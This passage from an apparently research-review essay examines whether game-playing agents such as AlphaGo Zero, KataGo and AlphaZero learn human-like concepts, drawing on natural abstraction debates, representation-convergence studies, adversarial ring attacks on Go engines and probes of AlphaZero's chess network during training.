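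Chan, Lang and Jenner also argue that redundancy depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose that two particles are always on the same side of a line, so that the position of either one reveals the side. We could also describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them. These two quantities no longer share that information, although the particles are the same. Wentworth replied that physical space supplies a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them, but the critics remained sceptical. His reply is less helpful in chess, where a queen can act across the whole board and a researcher could divide a game by squares, pieces, moves or phases of play.

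Many of the earlier theorems also applied only in the limit of infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts work over limited distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism and said the finite case had proved harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem partly addresses the criticism because it applies to finite observations and bounds the error.

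Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that nobody had run a major experiment on a hypothesis that Wentworth considers empirical. He answered that he was using small experiments to guide the theory and was not yet trying to produce proof that would persuade others.

Other critics doubt that abstractions belong to the world at all. *Abstractions are not Natural* overlaps with much of an earlier argument that they depend on the observer. Even temperature, a favourite example of a natural abstraction, requires choosing which details to average over. Observers who choose differently could form different concepts of the same gas. Wentworth's reply about physical space may limit this problem for gases, but it doesn't determine which details of a chess position to average over.

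### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has a conjecture about how the ease of interpreting models changes as they become stronger. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) describes Olah's thinking, though Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation.

On the conjectured curve, very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression, for example, is only a list of weights. Interpretability then falls as models become more complex but still lack the capacity for the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. An image classifier, for example, may identify an animal by the texture of its fur rather than its shape. Interpretability rises again as models approach human ability and acquire concepts like ours, then falls when they exceed human ability and find better concepts that are alien to us.

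The curve compares models of different strengths, but we can tentatively apply it to one agent during training. An agent that improves from random play to superhuman play would then pass through a stage with human-like concepts before developing alien ones. Since every superhuman agent would pass through this stage, passing through it would not help us predict a particular agent's final concepts. If strong convergence were true and agents converged on human concepts, the curve would not fall at the end.

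Olah conjectures that interpretability falls at some point above human level but doesn't specify where. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, yet probes still recover many human concepts from its network. An agent may add new concepts to its old ones instead of replacing them. It could then remain mostly interpretable while the concepts that determine its best moves are unfamiliar.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

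Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024, and researchers have tested it on vision and language networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that networks' representations converge as the networks grow and improve, even when some train on pictures and others on text. The common representation would reflect the statistical structure of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of objects.

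A standard test uses photographs with captions. For each photograph, a researcher lists the k other photographs with the most similar representations in a vision network, called its k nearest neighbours. The researcher then makes a second list using a language network's representations of the captions. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists. With 1,000 photographs and k = 10, unrelated networks would score about 1% (10/999) by chance. If the lists have three items in common on average, the score is 30%.

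Similarity scores can also be high for reasons other than shared content. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that a network's depth and width can distort measures of similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), this alternative rests on comparing each score with the score for randomly paired inputs, such as photographs with the wrong captions. Any similarity that remains after random pairing can't come from the content. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results.

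Agreement between networks also depends on how detailed the comparison is. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) argues that most of the evidence is observational and coarse-grained, and that the main difficulty lies in fine distinctions of context. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested this at larger scale and found that agreement between vision and language networks fell as the number of items grew while k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, stayed the same. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may be the other dogs, but in a very large one they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, which the captions might not mention. The networks seem to agree more on broad categories than on fine detail.

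People and AlphaZero learn chess from different samples of positions, which may be like photographs and captions recording different parts of the same scene. We might then expect both to treat an extra rook as an advantage, but to differ in which quiet positions they treat as similar.

Huh and colleagues reported that stronger language models agree better with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that among recent models, this agreement levels off as scores on reasoning tests rise. Herbst and colleagues found that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both findings could be right if recent gains in reasoning have little to do with how things look and poor captions hide some of the remaining agreement.

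Herbst and colleagues also found that separately trained vision and language networks sometimes agreed with each other more closely than networks trained to match pictures with text, but substantially less than two vision networks or two language networks did. This fits the weaker version of natural abstraction, in which agreement depends partly on shared data. It also suggests that two self-play agents may resemble each other more than either resembles a person, whatever order they learned in.

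*From Plato to Aristotle* orders tests of similarity from strict to lenient and describes what two networks share by which tests they pass. For instance, two networks may agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. The same approach could make "human-like final concepts" more precise for a chess agent. The agent might group positions as strong players do but give different weight to the differences between the groups.

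## Records of play in Go: familiar patterns, new moves and missing basics

The games an agent plays are the simplest record of what it has learned. In Go, researchers have these records for programs that first studied human games and for programs that taught themselves from scratch. Both kinds found moves that surprised experts, and some of the strongest self-taught programs lack an idea that any amateur can learn.

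### A few Go terms

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can never fill both.

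A joseki is a corner sequence that experts consider fair to both sides. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty and the defender adds a stone to get a second. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the group dies, or another of the defender's stones, which saves it. Since almost every move is forced, a beginner can work out the result by tracing a diagonal across the board.

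### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and when

In October 2017, shortly before AlphaZero, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, starting from random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a three-day run of 4.9 million games and give snapshots of its play from different stages.

| Hours of training | What the games show |
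|---|---|
| 3 | Greedy capturing of stones, much like a human beginner's play |
| 10 | A weak corner move is the program's favourite |
| 19 | The basics of territory, of influence (the effect of stones on the area around them) and of which groups live or die |
| 47 | The favourite corner sequence is the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play |
| 70 | A balanced game with several battles, which White wins by half a point |

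The program later preferred a new variation of the 3-3 invasion. Silver and colleagues also noted when each of five professional joseki first appeared in its games.

*Learning to Play* remarks that this progression reminds Go players of discovering the same joseki themselves, and that it is hard not to think of the program as human. But the AlphaGo Zero researchers chose those five joseki because professionals play them, so the timeline would look human even if the program had also tried hundreds of sequences that no person knew. A joseki's first appearance is also weak evidence that the program had learned it. AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each game partly at random to vary its games, so a sequence could turn up by chance before the program preferred it.

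*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the work, later recalled that AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that people play, then discarded some in favour of its own. The published timeline documents this for only a handful of sequences.

AlphaGo Zero's order of learning was only partly human-like. Ladders are among the first things that people learn about Go, but the program learned them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. This is probably because a long sequence of forced moves is easy for a person to follow but hard for this kind of program. Each layer of the network combines information only from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers to connect a ladder with a stone on the far side of the board. As in chess, the search also can't look far ahead early in training. Human beginners also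 usually have someone to show them how ladders work.

Similar programs have had the same trouble. ELF OpenGo, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. Yet it often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). The developer of KataGo, now the strongest open-source Go program, avoided some of this trouble by giving the network a map of the stones that a ladder could capture.

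The agent learned ladders late, which weakens the suggestion that difficulty forces every learner into the same order, because difficulty depends on the learner as well as on the game. It also means that researchers may be able to find agents that don't learn in a human-like order. Any test of whether the order of learning predicts the final concepts needs such agents for comparison.

### Learning from people and learning alone

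Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server used mainly by amateurs, to see what self-play added. They then tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, and AlphaGo Zero's in 49.0%. But when both networks used search, AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. This suggested to Silver and colleagues that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

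The figures support that reading only weakly. A network trained to copy people should predict their moves better, whatever the other network has learned. AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet it picked the professional's move about half the time, often from more than 200 legal moves. Silver and colleagues also trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, and its agreement with professionals rose to 51.3%. Because this network was larger and trained for longer, the cause of the rise is unclear. But the stronger player was closer to human play, which should not have happened if every gain beyond human strength led further away from human moves.

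The paper also compares how well the networks predicted the winners of the professional games, but its text and its table of results disagree. According to the text, the human-trained network did better. The table lists an average squared error of 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero, on a scale where calling every game even would score 0.25. If the table is right, the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win games between people, although it was worse at predicting their moves.

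AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero. But Master trained on human games first, and it also relied on features of the position that its designers had written by hand. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. This result compares the two programs' strength and provides little evidence about whether they had the same concepts.

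Starting an agent on human play also constrains it much less than keeping it close to human play throughout training. After the first stage, nothing in Master's training rewarded it for staying human-like.

### Move 37

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 also started by learning from human games. Its policy network first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play.

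AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players learn to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which normally gives the opponent too much territory underneath. Silver recalled that some players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake.

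In a statement after the match, reproduced by History of Information, DeepMind put the chance of a person playing the move at one in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015 and then advised its developers, explains on a Google Arts & Culture page that this figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. It is therefore a network's estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, and checking it would require showing the same position to tens of thousands of players.

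The same statement gives the same odds, one in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won. A person thought of that move, so a very low estimate shows that people seldom play a move, but not that the move depends on a concept they lack.

Fan Hui's reaction also suggests that people could understand move 37. According to a press report copied at cur.at, he was puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move connected with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played. He had spent months studying the program, so he was better prepared than a typical spectator. Still, if ten seconds and some practice were enough, the move probably combined ideas he already had.

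Fan Hui credits the move to AlphaGo's freedom from the tradition and teaching of human play. That freedom can't have come from the start of its training, when it learned by imitating people. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such a move during self-play, and that another training run might never have explored it. This seems plausible, but testing it would require retraining AlphaGo many times from different seeds. Whatever the cause, AlphaGo's developers made the start of its training as human as they could, and it still arrived at a move that almost no person would have played.

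### The early 3-3 invasion

The early 3-3 invasion changed how professionals open the game. Its novelty is easier to describe than that of move 37, which was played in one position in one game.

Players often begin by placing a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath at the 3-3 point. In the textbook sequence, the invader secures a small territory in the corner, and the other player gets a solid wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers regarded the invasion as a poor opening move because the wall can influence a large area while most of the board is empty.

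Baker and Hui (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo invaded early but left out two of the standard exchanges (four stones) near the edge of the board. Those exchanges make the corner safe but also complete the opponent's wall. Without them, the invader's stones are slightly less secure, but the invader can protect them later by escaping along the side or finishing the sequence. The opponent gets only moderate influence. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game.

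The invasion, the exchanges and the trade of territory for influence were familiar to human players. AlphaGo differed from them in its timing and in how highly it valued the wall. In the terms used earlier for chess, it seems to have used the same concepts as humans but weighted them differently.

Other examples from Baker and Hui fit the same description. In one game AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, despite a Go proverb that playing there leads only to defeat, because it rated keeping White's stones apart above what it gave up. In a family of joseki called the Magic Sword, it often let the opponent build a powerful wall and then played as if the wall were worth less than it looked. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, tried this variation in a tournament and won.

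AlphaGo began with human games and AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but both came to favour the 3-3 invasion and played it differently from the textbook version. The strength of the move could explain this similarity, as could the self-play that both programs went through. In either case, their early order of learning would not have helped anyone predict it.

### What people learned from the programs

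Professionals adopted some of these moves quickly, which offers another way to examine whether the underlying ideas were ever beyond human reach. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game.

They measured the quality of each move with KataGo. If KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the professional's move 52%, the move scored 100 − (55 − 52), or 97. They measured novelty by finding the first move that made a game different from every earlier game in the collection. If that was move 10, the game scored 60 − 10, or 50, so earlier departures scored higher.

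The quality of moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply, and novelty rose at about the same time. Before superhuman programs arrived, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09 points.

Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

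- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved as well.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had become different from every earlier one, so players could hardly have memorised what to do.
- Players gave better replies even just after an opponent had left the sequence that KataGo recommended.
- When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's match with Lee, the rise in novelty hardly changed. Most of the new sequences were therefore not copies of those games.

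The results suggest that players learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions, but they don't show exactly what. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether greater novelty caused the better play. The measure depends on KataGo's evaluations, so a professional who adopted one of its mistaken evaluations would score higher.

The ideas behind these moves spread easily among players, so they were probably close to what players already knew. Some may have appeared only in machine play for a few months, but professionals took them up within a year or two, mostly by studying game records and practising with programs, and commentators could explain them in ordinary Go vocabulary.

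However, the moves people adopted are a biased sample of the programs' new ideas, because players take up ideas they can understand and apply at the board. If AlphaGo Zero also had concepts too complicated for people, the moves based on them would have looked odd or pointless, and few players would have copied them. Human adoption therefore shows that people could learn some of the programs' new ideas, but not how many they couldn't learn.

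### A basic idea missing from superhuman programs

The clearest mismatch between people and Go programs is a basic skill that people have and a program lacks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo misjudges large groups that form a ring.

Researchers trained an attacking program through repeated games against KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed, and the attacker could query it to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker used a trick involving the scoring rules to get KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing, then trained a second attacker using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

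This attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones link up in a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. An ordinary player would notice that the ring was running out of liberties and save it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

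More search helps KataGo against the attacker but doesn't remove the problem. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

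The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method from its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS without computer assistance. He won even after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Other self-taught programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People did much better because they could adapt the method to each opponent. They have used it to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. Several separately trained agents therefore converged on a blind spot that people don't have.

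The safety of a ring-shaped group is the best example so far of a human-only concept, one that people have and a superhuman agent lacks. People treat any connected stones as one object and count its liberties, whatever its shape. The programs may fail because their networks compute a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This would work for nearly every shape, but in a ring the information could return to where it started, so that the network counts the same liberties more than once.

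If so, the weakness is also an example of the simplicity bias described earlier. Large rings are rare when a program plays only against itself, so a rule that fails on them causes very few errors for training to correct.

Wang and colleagues compared the activity of KataGo's network on a ring with its activity on a position where one changed stone broke the ring. The two patterns were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few parts of the network responded very differently. A probe might therefore detect rings in the network even though KataGo can't evaluate their safety.

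### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

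In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others. One of their own repairs alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The table gives the main results for attacks that use rings. Two figures come from the project's summaries, *Beyond the Board* for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits and *Iterated adversarial training* for the last row.

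| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same method | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, same method | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, same method | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
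| After nine rounds, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Each repair worked well against the attacks it was trained on and less well against new ones. The repairs also made attacks harder, since the newly trained attacker in the last two rows almost always lost once KataGo searched more deeply. The rows involve different attackers, so they don't show a steady trend.

The third repair replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Ring attacks beat this version too, so the old network design is not the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. In self-play, both sides have the same strength and habits, so training gives the program little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge.

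They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. It leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from taking stones back. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

Researchers still regarded the problem as open in 2025. That December, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* listed the attacks on KataGo among the imperfections of superhuman agents. The detailed tests described here include no networks later than 2024, so it is uncertain how KataGo's 2026 networks would do against a newly trained attacker.

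*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the original discovery, describes the discovery as a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its author thought the strength of that point depended on whether KataGo almost had the right concept, with a bug or two that more training could remove, or whether there would always be another exploit. The results of the later experiments fall between these possibilities, but closer to the second. KataGo's networks had to learn many of the variations separately, although to a person the new rings differ only subtly from the old ones and are just as easy to handle.

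The failed repairs are stronger evidence against natural abstraction than the original weakness is. Before 2022, KataGo had presumably seen very few large rings, like the person in Wentworth's example who has never seen snow. But that person would learn the concept quickly, while KataGo learned something narrower than the human concept even after training on many examples. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that Go networks are not the kind of general learners it is about.

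### What a record of play leaves out

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring weakness until their attacker found it. Anyone judging KataGo by its games would reasonably have concluded that it understood when a group was safe, because it played as if it did in almost every position people tried. A record of play can show that an agent's moves fit a concept in the recorded positions, but the agent may be following a different rule that produces the same moves there.

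A move may also come from calculation rather than a concept. Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and its network alone at 3,055. If a program finds a good move only after examining many continuations, the move reveals little about what the network knew beforehand. In the training timeline, for instance, the late appearance of ladders could reflect either what the network had learned about them or how deeply the search could follow them.

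Explanations that fit a few positions often fail on others. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models why a chess program preferred one move to another. Each explanation had to be a yes-or-no property of positions, which the researchers then tested on positions the models had not seen, including some deliberately similar ones. A property's score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of positions. Directly prompted models had average scores of 3% to 17%. Many of their explanations relied on an accidental detail, such as the square a queen stood on. People who explain move 37 from a single game could make the same mistake.

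The Go records suggest that departures from the human order of learning may be more informative than matches. AlphaGo Zero's trouble with ladders might have been a warning that such programs judge groups unusually, but its early capturing and familiar joseki were not. Ladders and rings both require a player to keep track of a fact about connected stones across a large part of the board, and ELF OpenGo had problems with both. This evidence comes from two weaknesses in one program, which people connected only afterwards, so the idea is a hypothesis to test on other agents. The test would need to distinguish when a network acquires a concept from when its search can compensate for lacking it.

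## Probing AlphaZero's chess network during training

McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's chess network without its search, because game records reflect both what the network has learned and what the search works out during play. At many checkpoints, from the first random weights to the end of training, they tested which human concepts probes could recover from the network, which concepts predicted its value output, and which opening moves its policy output favoured. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, also compared versions of the program by studying games between them.

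### The concepts and the probes

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine that evaluates a position by combining scores for material, mobility, threats, king safety and other features. McGrath and colleagues used these scores and added 116 concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Every concept is a formula, so a computer could label as many positions as the researchers needed. But the formulas only approximate human understanding. For example, Stockfish scores king safety partly by counting attackers and pawns that shelter the king, and a grandmaster may judge the same position differently.

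For each concept, the researchers trained a separate probe at every layer of each checkpoint they examined. A probe for a graded concept has weights w and a constant b, chosen to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here zₙ is the layer's activity for position n, cₙ is the concept's true value there, and N is the number of positions. The first term is the probe's average squared error. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which makes the probe sparse, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty makes it harder for a probe to fit accidental patterns or to compute the concept itself when the network has not.

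To calculate r², the researchers divided the probe's squared error on new positions by the squared error from always guessing the average, then subtracted the result from 1. If the two errors are 1 and 4, for example, r² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positions so that guessing would be right half the time, then rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

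McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw description of the board, on the untrained network and on random labels. These comparisons matter because probes can read some concepts even if the network has learned nothing. For example, the number of pieces each side has can be read from the input at every stage of training. The difference between the two sides' material becomes readable only after training, which suggests the network has learned to compute it.

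The researchers used the same test positions at every checkpoint, so a rising score reflects a change in the network, not in the positions. Because all the positions came from human games, the tests don't cover positions that are common in self-play but rare in human play.

### The order in which concepts appeared

Most concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. Their probe scores then rose quickly. The probe for Stockfish's total evaluation began to improve after 16,000 steps, passed an r² of 0.75 at the tenth layer by 64,000, and levelled off at 128,000.

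To see which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's evaluations of positions, the researchers predicted its value output from a weighted combination of concept scores, as described earlier. They first put the scores on a common scale to make the weights comparable. The weights and the opening moves give the following timeline.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learned most of what it would learn about material, which began to affect the value output noticeably at about 16,000 steps |
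| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight |
| 25,000–60,000 | The policy output came to favour recognisable openings |
| 128,000 onwards | The relative values of the pieces settled near the conventional ones |

The training steps in the table are approximate. The 2021 version of the study reports the first use of material at 16,000 steps. For the 2022 version, McGrath and colleagues combined three seeds and tested when each weight first differed from zero by more than chance would explain. By that test, they found that material mattered from 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered only after 8,000, and their weights stayed small until 32,000.

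Material comes before king safety by either standard, but the place of space, which Stockfish measures by counting safe squares near the centre, depends on the standard. Space appears late and has little weight in the 2021 version, but in the 2022 version it becomes significant at 2,000 steps, together with material. A researcher comparing AlphaZero with human beginners could therefore make the order look more or less human by choosing a different criterion. Space is probably not among the first ideas most beginners learn, so its late appearance in the 2021 version would be the closer match.

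The change in openings was sudden. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy spread probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. It then shifted to e4, the two-square advance of the king's pawn, within about 10,000 steps. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the probability of Black's four most familiar replies to e4 rose from 20%, the chance level for four moves out of 20, to 80%. The network also briefly favoured an early advance of White's queen's pawn after both sides had moved their king's pawns, then dropped it for the standard knight move.

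McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn the value of the pieces before it could recognise a good opening. A small advantage from the opening affects results only once both sides stop giving pieces away. This explanation applies to any learner that improves by playing opponents of its own strength, so it gives little reason to think that AlphaZero's later concepts will also resemble ours.

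The number of steps before openings appear depends partly on the training settings. AlphaZero generated its self-play games with a copy of the network that it replaced every 1,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues expect that replacing it more or less often would change when openings appear. They ruled out the random-move games that the network first trained on as an explanation for the delay, because the network used these up in under 250 steps, long before openings emerged.

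Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, later repeated part of the AlphaZero study on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose volunteers contribute computing power to train networks by AlphaZero's method. They probed 12 checkpoints for eight chess concepts, with random labels as a control, and describe the results as strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. The number of games per checkpoint varied, so they could compare the general course of learning but not match it step for step.

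This replication makes it unlikely that the findings are specific to DeepMind's software. But Leela's networks had the same architecture and learned in the same way, so, like extra AlphaZero training runs with different random seeds, they provide no comparison with agents that learn in a different order.

### Kramnik's assessment

McGrath and colleagues gave Kramnik 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero. Before seeing any of the other results, he studied the games and described how the versions differed.

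The version trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one trained for 16,000. Kramnik thought the weaker version valued the pieces only crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version by 79 wins to one, with 20 draws. He thought the main difference between these two was king safety, because the weaker version underestimated attacks against it and overestimated its own attacks.

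The 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted pieces that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in positional play and endgames. The published results for this pairing are 52 wins, 20 draws and eight losses, which add up to 80 games instead of 100, so at least one figure must be wrong.

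Kramnik's account matches the probe results in putting material first and king safety next, and those results couldn't have influenced him. But a world champion who sees one version outplay another will look for ideas he knows, such as king safety. If the stronger version had also learned an idea that no person has, he would probably have noticed only some odd moves that turned out well.

McGrath and colleagues tested Kramnik's remark that tactical skill seemed to come before positional skill. They had versions of AlphaZero play from ten tactical openings and ten quiet, positional ones that Kramnik had chosen. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games, 100 from each of ten openings. The last column gives the stronger version's lead, calculated from these results.

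| Versions compared | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 and 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 365 |
| 64,000 and 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 and 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 152 |
| 128,000 and 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 123 |

The later version gained more in tactical openings both times, but only by 22 and 29 Elo points. Even if we treat all the games as independent, the first gap in average score is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The second is about 2.6, but the games aren't fully independent because each set uses only ten openings. A different choice of openings might have changed the result.

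The pattern also doesn't fit the claim well. If AlphaZero had learned tactics first and positional play afterwards, we would expect the positional gains to catch up in the later comparison, but the tactical gains were still larger. A simpler explanation is that quiet openings produce more draws, which hide differences in strength. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence and say other explanations are possible. They left the test out of the main text of the 2022 version. These games give little support to Kramnik's impression, though it may still be right.

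### Five centuries of first moves

AlphaZero's openings also allow a comparison with human history. McGrath and colleagues sampled recorded games from the fifteenth century onwards and measured how varied White's first moves were. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of move i. If everyone plays the same move, the entropy is 0 bits. An even choice among all 20 possible moves gives log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Calculating 2^H converts an entropy back into a number of equally likely moves.

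| Source | Earlier entropy | Later entropy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start and end of training | 4.32 bits (20 moves) | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs (about 7 to 8 moves) |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 and late twentieth century | 0.33 bits (1.3 moves) | 1.87 bits (3.7 moves) |

AlphaZero and human players developed their choice of first move in opposite orders. AlphaZero began by playing every first move and narrowed its choice during training, while people began with an overwhelming preference for e4 and later played a wider range of moves.

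Some of the contrast comes from differences between the two records. An untrained network gives every move equal probability, so AlphaZero's entropy starts at the maximum, whereas the human record starts with people who already knew how to play. Only 135 of the recorded human games are from before 1800. AlphaZero's training also added randomness to its self-play games to encourage exploration, which probably raised its final entropy.

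The human and AlphaZero histories began at opposite extremes of entropy but moved closer together, with the difference falling from about 4 bits to 1 bit, using AlphaZero's average of 2.86. So at least by this crude measure, a very different order led to a more similar result. Similar entropy doesn't mean the same moves, though, and late in training AlphaZero shifted towards advancing the queen's pawn, while e4 remained popular with people. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading much into that preference, because self-play used quick games with added randomness.

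### One opening and four runs

The clearest difference between runs of AlphaZero is in the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White brings out a bishop on the third move. Black's main replies are the Berlin defence, which attacks White's central pawn with a knight, and the older pawn move to a6, which attacks the bishop. The table shows the policy output's probabilities for Black's replies after a million training steps, in the two runs compared earlier and two more.

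| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Each main reply ended up as the preferred move in two runs. In the run the researchers show in detail, the Berlin defence became the preferred reply after about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training, and remained so.

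The final difference here is a choice between moves that many players consider equally good. If both moves lead to equal positions, a learner has no reason to prefer either, and its choice may have little to do with its concepts. The result may therefore not support the theory of path dependence, although it appears to match the theory's prediction that a shared order of learning can lead to different ends.

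Individual runs didn't split evenly between the two moves, though McGrath and colleagues might have expected them to, given how varied AlphaZero's first moves were. The training loop could explain this. The policy guides the search and then learns from it, so a small early lead could grow until one move had nearly all the probability, even if neither was better.

The different replies could still lead to different knowledge. The Berlin often leads to an endgame that players have analysed deeply, so a network that favours it will see more of those positions than one that prefers a6, and might learn finer distinctions there. Testing this would require giving all four networks positions from both lines and comparing their value outputs and representations. If the networks all evaluated the positions in the same way, they would differ only in which reply they prefer.

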